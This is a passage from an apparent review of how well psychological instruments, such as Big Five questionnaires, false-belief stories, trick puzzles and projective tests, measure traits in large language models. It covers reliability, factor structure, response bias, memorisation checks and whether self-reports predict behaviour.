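*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case that models' scores can meet psychologists' standards. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published it as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and scales for 11 related characteristics, such as aggression and creativity.

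To obtain varied answers, the researchers combined 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") with five versions of the instructions and five of the answer scale. This gave 1,250 response profiles per model. They presented each item in a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

The scores had to pass several checks:

- **Reliability.** Alpha and two related measures had to reach at least 0.70 for each trait.
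- **Convergent validity.** Scores for the same trait on the two Big Five questionnaires had to correlate at 0.60 or more.
- **Discriminant validity.** That correlation had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The models in the invented table would fail here.
- **Criterion validity.** Scores had to relate to other scales as they do in people. For example, agreeable respondents should report less aggression.

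Here are the convergent and discriminant results for some of the models:

| Model | Correlation for the same trait | Lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
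| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

All six base models failed. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally did better, and five met both thresholds. Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 540B did best overall, with alphas between 0.95 and 0.98. Alphas this high don't require strong correlations between items, because the longer questionnaire has 60 items per trait, and with that many items an average correlation of 0.24 is enough for an alpha of 0.95.

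Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to shape the scores by putting trait adjectives such as "talkative" in the prompt. Qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" specified one of nine levels for a trait. In 11 of 12 models, the requested level and the resulting score correlated at 0.80 or more on average. In Flan-PaLM 540B, moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the median score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. The largest model tested from each of four families also wrote social media posts under the same prompts, and a text-analysis tool rated the personality expressed in the posts. Those ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people.

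### What prompted variation can show

In this study, all the differences between respondents came from the prompts. A capable model prompted to act as an extremely talkative person will give talkative answers and write talkative posts, so the two will correlate even if the model has no particular level of talkativeness without such a prompt. The correlation of 0.67 shows that a model can play a part consistently across two tasks, but it is not evidence about the character of the unprompted model.

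Most of the 50 self-descriptions do not mention a trait, but a model that infers from one that the person is outgoing will give outgoing answers on both questionnaires, because the items have similar meanings. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suggest that models emulate personality through the same mechanisms that help them follow instructions and understand language.

They also decided against factor analysis as a formal check, partly because reusing 50 descriptions in different combinations did not create enough random variation between individuals, but they ran one as an exploration. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72 per cent of the items belonged to the factor that human data would predict. In Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, less than 45 per cent did, although that model had met both thresholds in the table above. A model's scale scores can therefore meet the thresholds even when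 many of the items do not group as they do in human data.

### The missing five factors

Sühr and colleagues' main test was factor analysis. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the 60-item version of the Big Five Inventory, using 100 personas from Serapio-García and colleagues. In human data, the items form five blocks, and the reverse-keyed items within each block load with the opposite sign. None of the three models produced five clean blocks, whether or not its earlier answers were in the context. Only GPT-4's answers showed limited signs of a separation between the reverse-keyed items and the others.

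This problem could not be seen from alpha, which was 0.85 for Llama 2, 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.90 for GPT-4 when each item was given in a separate prompt, compared with 0.87 for people. Sühr and colleagues conclude that these values cannot be used as evidence of reliability, because the calculation assumes a factor model that does not fit the data.

The five-factor model scored between 0.24 and 0.58 for the language models on the comparative fit index, one of several fit measures used, where 0.95 or more is acceptable. It scored only 0.71 for people, so failing the threshold does not by itself distinguish language models from humans. A hundred respondents is also a small sample for 60 items, which tends to worsen the fit.

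Testing one trait at a time gives a better comparison. With a single factor for each trait, the fit averaged 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4 when it could see its earlier answers. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower parts, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. Among the language models, the fit rose only for Llama 2 when it could see its earlier answers, from 0.49 to 0.61. When the researchers added a factor for acquiescence, the human data reached or came very close to acceptable fit, but the calculation found no solution for any of the language models. Sühr and colleagues could not run the full test of measurement invariance because it requires a factor model that already fits each group.

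Sühr and colleagues note that their disagreement with Serapio-García and colleagues may come from the questionnaire, which was five times longer in the earlier study, or from the models. GPT-4o's better results suggest that newer models may be better at playing a varied set of people.

### Four hundred runs of the same model

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 British adults with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The runs used randomly chosen temperatures and no personas. Both the adults and the models answered the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which measures traits such as sadistic cruelty.

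The human answers to the HEXACO-60 mostly grouped as the theory predicts. The models' answers formed largely arbitrary groups. In both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which suggests that the direction of an item's wording influenced the answers more than its topic did. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible.

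Peereboom and colleagues also show that checking only total scores can mislead. People who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on the dark traits, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were also negative, from −0.22 to −0.24. A researcher might have taken this as evidence that the questionnaires work for GPT-4, despite the disorder among the items. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlations were about +0.4, so runs that scored higher on honesty and humility also tended to score higher on the dark traits.

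Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to this design. They treated each model as a population, but if a model is more like one individual, 400 runs are like one person filling in the same form 400 times. Suppose that person is very patient and sometimes ticks 4 instead of 5 by accident. The accidents will not group into personality traits, even though the person has the trait of patience. So the missing structure could mean that GPT-4 has no traits, or only that the runs differed by chance.

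### When the direction of an item matters more than its content

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) avoided this problem by treating each of 56 instruction-tuned models as one respondent. They gave each model the same 300-item questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used, presenting each item in a new conversation, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

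Their method separates a trait from a response bias, a general lean towards one end of the answer scale. Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, before anyone flips the scores. On a five-point scale, the estimates are

trait = 3 + (4.2 − 3.4) / 2 = 3.4

bias = (4.2 + 3.4) / 2 − 3 = 0.8

The forward-keyed items alone would give this model an extraversion score of 4.2, and the reverse-keyed items alone would give 6 − 3.4, or 2.6. A researcher could make the model look outgoing or withdrawn by choosing which items to use. The bias estimate is half the acquiescence score that Sühr and colleagues calculated, so their 0.6 for GPT-4 corresponds to a bias of 0.3.

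Differences in a trait move respondents' two unflipped averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the averages across respondents, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9 per cent of the differences between people and 84 per cent of those between models. Across all five traits, the share was 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models.

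This bias is broader than acquiescence, because some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. It also inflates reliability. Meyer and colleagues calculated the average correlation between items for 29 scales and tasks about personality and risk-taking. The average was lower when a larger share of items was reverse-keyed, and this relationship was much stronger in the models (*r* = −0.95) than in people (−0.41).

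Suppose, for example, that a bias makes all the unflipped answers on a four-item scale correlate at 0.8. If no item is reverse-keyed, alpha is 0.94. If one item is reverse-keyed, flipping its scores turns three of the six correlations into −0.8, so the average correlation and alpha are both zero.

The sample limits how far this applies to the best current assistants. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and five of these answered every item with the same number. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, showed less bias, but the correlation between their two averages was still positive.

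The percentages also describe differences between models, so a trait that all the models share would not show up in them. If every developer trained its assistant to be equally patient, patience would account for none of the differences. In this study, though, most trait estimates were close to the midpoint of the scale, which fits what Salecha and colleagues saw when they gave GPT-4 one item at a time.

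### One factor in place of several

Two other studies from 2026 also used separate models as respondents. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first checked whether Big Five items make sense for a language model. The original items did not meet their standard for content validity, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best of five questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families.

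Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also so highly correlated, at 0.92 or above, that they were effectively a single trait, much like those of the invented models at the start of this section. Because the items had been adapted, the missing structure is less likely to be the result of giving a machine questions meant for humans.

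Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. This could help explain the collapse. If some models have had more of this training than others, they will score higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness and the other desirable traits together, so those traits will correlate across models.

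In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, on topics from personality to anxiety and religious belief, with one item per prompt. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for common patterns across the questionnaires. A single component, which they call the "Pinocchio dimension", explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in those scores, and the next explained 12.0 per cent.

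They interpret the component partly as a model's readiness to claim inner experience. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human, disagreement between models fell more for some items than for others. A score based mainly on the items with the largest drops had a correlation of 0.86 with the component. Psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated the items. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones, and the link with desirability was stronger. Six rated properties together explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how items related to the component.

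Response bias may also contribute, but a habit of agreeing with everything is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Such a habit would make nearly all items relate positively to the component, but some had a strong negative relationship with it.

Plisiecki and colleagues reduced the whole Big Five questionnaire to a single score before looking for shared patterns, so their study cannot test whether models have the Big Five traits. They also stress that a model's agreement with a statement about inner experience does not establish that the model has inner experience.

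### Why 3 per cent and 47.1 per cent are compatible

The 3 per cent figure is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between models. It is small when models get similar scores, regardless of how the differences between them are structured.

The 47.1 per cent figure describes only the pattern of differences between models. Plisiecki and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every questionnaire had the same spread across models. If the models' averages ranged from 3.9 to 4.1 on one questionnaire and from 2 to 5 on another, both would count equally. One component can therefore explain nearly half of the differences even when they are tiny.

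If both figures applied to the same data, the component would account for 47.1 per cent of 3 per cent, or about 1.4 per cent of the total variance. This is only an illustration, because the studies used different models and questionnaires. But the two findings are compatible. Models may differ little overall, and much of the difference may follow one pattern that human questionnaires were not designed to measure.

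The 81 to 90 per cent that Meyer and colleagues attribute to bias is also a share of the differences between models, not of any one model's answer.

### What counts as a respondent

The Big Five traits come from differences between people. To look for them in language models, a researcher has to decide what corresponds to a person, and each choice tests something different.

| Respondent | Source of the differences | What a human-like structure would suggest |
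|---|---|---|
| A persona in the prompt | The description the model receives | The model can represent how traits vary among people |
| One run of a model | Random choice of words | The model drifts between coherent characters from run to run |
| A separate model | Training data, size and post-training | Models differ from each other along the same lines as people |

The same items can give opposite results depending on whether a study compares personas played by one model or compares different models. The 300-item questionnaire has roughly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so a response bias alone could not give it a high alpha. When Flan-PaLM 540B played people with different backgrounds, alpha was at least 0.95 for every trait, so its answers to opposite items mostly moved in opposite directions. When Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models on the same questionnaire, the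 answers to opposite items moved together. The studies used different models, but their results are compatible, because a model may be able to reproduce the differences between extraverts and introverts even if models do not differ from one another in that way.

Researchers can use personas to simulate survey respondents, and repeated runs to measure how precise one model's score is. To claim that one assistant is more agreeable than another, they need to test separate models. But some models are closely related, such as the different versions of Llama, so 50 models provide less independent evidence than 50 unrelated people.

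Anyone who tests only one model cannot run a factor analysis across models, but can still compare that model's scores on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

### What structure can reveal about memorisation

A human-like factor structure would not rule out memorisation. Articles about the Big Five contain tables of loadings and correlations, and a model could reproduce the human pattern from them. It could also infer the pattern from the meaning of the items, as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did when they predicted correlations between personality items. The good results for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o are compatible with either explanation.

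The absence of that structure is more informative, because it counts against two explanations. If models had human-like traits, their differences should group as people's do. Their answers should also show the same correlations as people's, including the untidy ones, if they were simply copying questionnaires completed by many different people. The simulated Lithuanian employees also fit poorly with simple copying, because their answers were more coherent than those of real people.

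This test does not rule out other kinds of memory. A model that had memorised the average human answer to every item would give the same answers on each run, and without variation there would be no factor structure. A model that knew the scoring key could also use it to look good on every trait, which would merge the traits into one factor. Models that lack the human factors could still have traits of another kind. Researchers who wrote items specifically for models found five factors, including verbosity and responsiveness.

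Peereboom and colleagues' two questionnaires do not provide a direct test of memory, because neither produced a human-like structure that memory could explain. The second, the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, came out in December 2021, three months after the training data for their versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, and neither model's answers to it were suitable for factor analysis. The answers to the older HEXACO-60 did not have a sensible structure either.

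A better test would start from a case where the structure does appear, such as GPT-4o with personas. Researchers could write new items, check that both the new and the published items produce five factors in people, and then give both sets to the same personas. If the five factors were clear with the published items and weak with the new ones, the model's memory of the questionnaire would be the likely source of the structure.

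## Checking the behavioural tasks for memorisation

To test whether a model acts as its questionnaire answers suggest, researchers often give it tasks from psychology experiments. In the classic conformity experiment, a participant judges the length of lines after several other people have given an obviously wrong answer. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and pictures, and their speed suggests which groups and qualities they associate. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and gradually learn that the two with the biggest wins lose money overall. Researchers also use stories about characters with false beliefs, and arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer.

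Textbooks and websites describe all of these tasks at length, usually with the typical human result. A model may therefore behave like the participants, or avoid their mistakes, because descriptions of the experiment were in its training data. This can make a questionnaire look valid when it isn't. If the training data included the claim that agreeable people conform more, a model could describe itself as agreeable and then conform, and the two results would match without any underlying disposition. Memorisation can also hide a real tendency. A model that usually gives in to a majority might resist one in the line experiment because the accounts it was trained on present conforming as a mistake.

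### Three versions of the same task

Researchers can check for memorisation by giving a model the original task, a new task with the same structure, and an altered task that looks like the original but has a different correct answer.

The bat-and-ball problem shows why all three are useful. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs $0.10, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs $0.05.

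Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) used a new version of the bat-and-ball problem in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*. A rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker, so the rice cooker costs (200 − 40) / 2, or $80. In an altered version of the original problem, the bat costs $1.00 instead of $1.00 more than the ball, so the intuitive answer of $0.10 for the ball is correct.

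| How the model answers | Original | New | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out each sum | $0.05 | $80 | $0.10 |
| Recalls the famous answer | $0.05 | Unpredictable | $0.05 |
| Recalls the method: subtract, then halve | $0.05 | $80 | $0.05 |
| Only subtracts | $0.10 | $160 | $0.10 |

A model that has learned the method for this type of puzzle will pass the new version and fail only the altered one. A model that just subtracts will pass the altered version but fail the other two.

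An answer of $0.05 to the altered bat-and-ball problem suggests that the model recalled the answer to the original. However, the model might instead have assumed that the user had misquoted a famous puzzle. Telling it that the wording is intentional would help rule this out.

Some tasks have no correct answer, so researchers have to alter them in a way that changes what a participant responding to the situation would do. In the usual version of the card game, decks A and B lose money in the long run, and C and D make money. If a researcher swaps the payoffs and the model still chooses mostly C and D, its choices follow the published result rather than its winnings. In the conformity experiment, researchers could have the majority give the right answer. A model that contradicts the majority is probably reacting to the famous study. The Implicit Association Test is harder to adapt because it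 relies on reaction times. Researchers usually have to ask a language model to pair words instead, which is already a different task.

### Trick sums and riddles

Hagendorff and Fabi tested language models on 150 newly written problems of three types, including the bat-and-ball type. One version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7 per cent of them and the right answer to 5.3 per cent. GPT-4 got almost 99 per cent right.

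They also removed whatever made the problems misleading, such as the words "more than". GPT-3 then got 95 per cent right. Its score on the bat-and-ball type rose from zero to 100 per cent, as predicted in the table for a model that only subtracts. GPT-3's mistakes on the new problems therefore seem to come from a shortcut rather than recalled answers. The researchers gave the altered problems only to GPT-3, so GPT-4's high score could still partly reflect a memorised method.

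In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues later compared original and altered puzzles directly. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday. The researchers gave both sets to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

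| Correct answers (per cent) | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

The human results show that the altered riddles were not unusually hard. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8 per cent of their wrong answers.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested recall by giving each model the first 40 per cent of every original riddle and asking for the rest. Models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is better evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy alone, because general difficulty with altered riddles could explain the drop but not its link to recall.

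The models in that study did not reason step by step, although doing so helps on such problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy averaged 0.96 on 50 textbook probability exercises and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 0.84. When the researchers disguised famous paradoxes, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average, and the worst performers were models that answered without reasoning.

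One of their problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it, and switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door with a sheep behind it, and the sheep turns out to be the ordinary one.

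If the contestant's first door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had a one in two chance of doing so. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he could not have revealed it. The probability that the first door hides the valuable sheep is therefore

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

so the contestant should stay. Several models gave the famous answer and switched.

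Avena and colleagues note that some of the stronger models recognised the original problems despite the disguise, so even the scores on disguised problems may partly reflect recall. Both studies date from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

A model can also switch back and forth between the tempting answer and the correct one during training, as the larger of two OLMo 3 models did on variants of these sums in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026).

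### Altered false-belief stories

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could pass false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99 per cent probability as the word for what Sam believes is in the bag.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that Sam no longer had any reason to believe the label:

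| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam cannot read | 98 |
| A friend whom Sam believes has said it is popcorn | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 wrongly assigned a 99 per cent probability to the basket.

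Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. It is less clear what GPT-3.5 did instead. It may have repeated a familiar pattern or, as Ullman acknowledges, misunderstood the scene. The results were also fragile, since an earlier version of the paper reported an additional failure that apparently came from an accidental double space in the prompt.

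Ullman's stories might since have entered training data, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories with the same kinds of alteration for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. On five of the seven kinds they report, Claude with reasoning scored 10 points out of 10, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1 scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. Claude without reasoning scored 7. These models do far better than GPT-3.5 did, and reasoning seems to make them less likely to answer as if the story followed the familiar pattern.

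On the other two kinds, almost every model scored zero, but the scoring of at least one is questionable. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower as soon as he returns. In Ullman's version of this alteration, the character looks around the room before the question is asked. De Haan and colleagues left out that detail, so "on the chest" is a reasonable answer. Testing the altered stories on people first, as in the riddle study, would have shown whether people agreed with the answer key.

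Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it solves the stories. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, did this mainly with Qwen2.5 14B. They copied the output of individual attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, from one prompt to another and measured how the answer changed. One group of heads tracked whether a character's belief was out of date. Largely the same heads tracked whether a photograph was out of date and whether a copied list in a Python program still matched the original.

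The researchers then took the signal for "out of date" from the photograph prompts and added it to the heads during the belief stories. It changed the answers slightly more than the signal from the belief stories did, and the signal from Python code had about three quarters of the effect. A model that had only memorised Sally-Anne stories, the best-known false-belief tests, would be unlikely to use the same components for Python. But the stories used just three simple plots, and Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still rely on a very abstract template.

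### Checking picture tests

Psychologists use projective tests to infer personality from how people interpret something ambiguous. In the Thematic Apperception Test, people make up a story about a picture, and in the Rorschach test they describe what they see in an inkblot. The classic pictures and their usual interpretations are widely available, as questionnaires are, so these tests may be no harder for a model to game.

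Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, used three kinds of question to check whether models knew the pictures:

| Subject | What the researchers asked | Strong evidence of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the picture is from a famous test, and which card it is | The model names the test or the card |
| Standard interpretation | For a story about the picture | The story closely follows the classic interpretation |
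| Background and scoring | When the picture was made and which trait it assesses | The model gives facts that are not visible in the picture |

They report results for one picture and one model, Google's Gemini, and find strong evidence on all three. Gemini named the Thematic Apperception Test, identified the picture as card 12F and listed common themes in people's stories, such as conflict between generations.

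However, Gemini's reply also mentions GenPT, the researchers' new method. The conversation may therefore have included information about their project, which would have made it easier for Gemini to guess that the picture came from a projective test. Repeating the questions in new conversations, with more pictures and models, would give stronger evidence.

Wang and colleagues replaced the classical material with 28 pictures and 13 inkblots from image generators, plus 97 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. Psychologists and art experts reviewed the images. A model can't have memorised these images, but it may still recognise the type of test. One of the inkblot prompts was for a shape that suggests a bat or a moth, which people also often see in the classical inkblots.

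New material also didn't guarantee a valid test. Models played 15 characters with known levels of depression risk, and other models tried to infer each character's level from the responses. Each of these scoring models identified the right level for between three and six characters, while a standard depression questionnaire did so for two. With four possible levels, random guessing would get 3.75 right on average.

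### Predicting unpublished experiments

A model can't recall the result of an experiment that nobody had published when its training data ended. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. GPT-4 can't have been repeating the unpublished results, though it may have drawn on similar experiments.

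Predictions of published studies are weaker evidence. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics literature, much of which the model could have read.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained Qwen2.5 14B further on people's answers drawn from a collection of 210 experiments. On studies left out of that training, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better than before. The original training data may have included text about those studies, but both versions of the model were trained on that data, so prior exposure alone doesn't explain the improvement.

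### The dispute over Centaur

The best-known attempt to predict human behaviour in this way is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by training a Llama model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure. These changed experiments correspond to the new version in the three-version method.

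Some critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanisms and could fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about a task in which people can either plan ahead or repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur reproduces the human mix of these strategies but has no explicit mechanism for planning. Its average negative log-likelihood on people's choices is 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of about 60 per cent (e^−0.51) for the choice a person made, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

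In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the task instructions, for example by telling Centaur always to choose a particular option. Centaur often continued to predict the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it relies heavily on patterns in the choices themselves. But it was fine-tuned only to predict human choices, so its failure to follow an unusual instruction doesn't show that it had memorised the experiments.

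### Predicting people and behaving like them

Even perfect predictions of human behaviour would not show that a model behaves the same way. GPT-4 could correctly predict that many people will answer $0.10 to the bat-and-ball sum and still answer $0.05 itself, as its results on the newly written sums suggest. A model could also predict how often people give in to a wrong majority without ever doing so itself.

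Researchers need separate prompts to ask what most people would do and what the model itself chooses. Only the model's own choices can help to check whether a questionnaire score of 4.5 for agreeableness reflects a disposition. If a model predicts people well, researchers should interpret those choices more cautiously, because a model that knows the typical result of an experiment can reproduce it whenever it takes the prompt as a request to act like a participant.

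## Comparing what models say with what they do

If a questionnaire score reflects a disposition, a model that scores higher for patience should also be more patient with customers. Researchers can test this by ranking models by score and by behaviour, then checking whether the rankings agree. A poor match is evidence against the questionnaire only if the comparison was reasonably likely to detect a link between scores and behaviour if one existed.

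### What makes the comparison fair

The measure of behaviour has to be reliable. A model may be curt with one customer because of an odd phrase in the prompt, so a single conversation is weak evidence of how it usually behaves. Averaging over many conversations makes the measure more reliable, and we can calculate the improvement with the formula for Cronbach's alpha. If behaviour in any two conversations correlates at only 0.1 across models, the average over 20 conversations has a reliability of 20 × 0.1 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or 0.69.

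The models also have to differ in the trait being measured. If all of them are equally patient, even accurate patience scores will barely correlate with their behaviour.

Models should be held to a realistic human standard, because broad traits predict single acts only weakly in people too. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel estimated that questionnaire traits typically correlate at 0.20 to 0.30 with behaviour measured in other ways. When Song and colleagues checked the profiles they had derived from reply probabilities against human data, they found that people's questionnaire profiles were also only weakly related to the individual replies those people identified with. A correlation of 0.2 with one act would therefore not set models apart from people, though a correlation near zero with an average over many acts would be stronger evidence of a difference.

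### Comparing runs of the same model

For *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han's team gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, or self-control. The models ranged from a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

| Task | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
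|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card costs points and ends the game | Risk-taking |
| Word association | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Stereotyping |
| Factual questions | Answers, rates its confidence, then rates the same answer again | Overconfidence, and inconsistency between the two ratings |
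| Moral dilemmas | Answers yes or no, then answers again after the user takes the opposite view | Sycophancy, or giving in to the user |

The team used research on people to predict the direction of each relationship. Extraverts should take more risks, for example, and agreeable respondents should give in more often. The models' results went in the predicted direction 45 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the trait, with neuroticism lowest and agreeableness highest. Chance would give 50 per cent, which was within the 95 per cent interval for every trait. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, at 82 per cent.

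However, these percentages come from separate regressions for each model and task, not from comparisons between agreeable and disagreeable models. The regressions test, for example, whether GPT-4o gave in more often in the runs where it described itself as more agreeable. The runs differed only in temperature, chance and which of three bland system prompts they used. As with Peereboom and colleagues' 400 runs per model, a model with a perfectly stable trait would show no pattern. The predictions also specify only a direction, so nobody can say how large the relationships would be in people doing the same tasks.

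The team argues that contamination doesn't undermine the result, because training on text about the questionnaires and tasks would not by itself make a model's answers match its behaviour. This is reasonable, because models that simply reproduced published findings about people would have shown the expected match.

### Using personas to create larger differences

Pengrui Han's team also used persona prompts, which create much more variation than repeated runs. One set told the models to be "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" or something similar. The team then tested how well the questionnaire and the moral dilemmas revealed whether the prompt had included a persona.

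Agreeableness scores on the questionnaire strongly predicted whether the model had been given the agreeableness persona. A score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by about 37 to 81, depending on the style of prompt (regression coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.38. A self-regulation persona also raised the matching questionnaire score but had no significant effect on the card game.

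The choice of tasks may explain some of this gap. A compassionate person has no obvious reason to abandon a moral judgement because someone disagrees, and a yes-or-no answer gives little opportunity to show compassion. When Serapio-García and colleagues had models write social media posts, persona prompts changed the posts and the questionnaire scores together. So a persona can affect what a model does, but one that changes its questionnaire score won't necessarily affect how it does a particular task.

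### Matching the task to the statement

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, linked questionnaire and behaviour much more closely by building each task from a questionnaire statement. They collected 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that could be reworded as advice. For example, they turned a statement about putting yourself in someone's shoes when you are upset with them into a recommendation to do so.

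A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement. In one, someone has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked that each scenario offered a real choice between an action that fitted the statement and one that went against it, and 2,262 scenarios passed. When the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, the rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 per cent, which shows that the checkers took the job seriously.

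Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times in its own words and was instructed to recommend one of the two actions. Ten people also chose their preferred action. To compare advice with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios where less than 70 per cent of people agreed on the action. A model that generally favours spontaneity might still advise against a plainly reckless spontaneous act, and this would not make its self-report wrong.

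All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-reports often did not predict which models would give more impulsive, assertive or empathetic advice. Even within one model, stronger agreement with a statement was not reliably associated with advice that matched it, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

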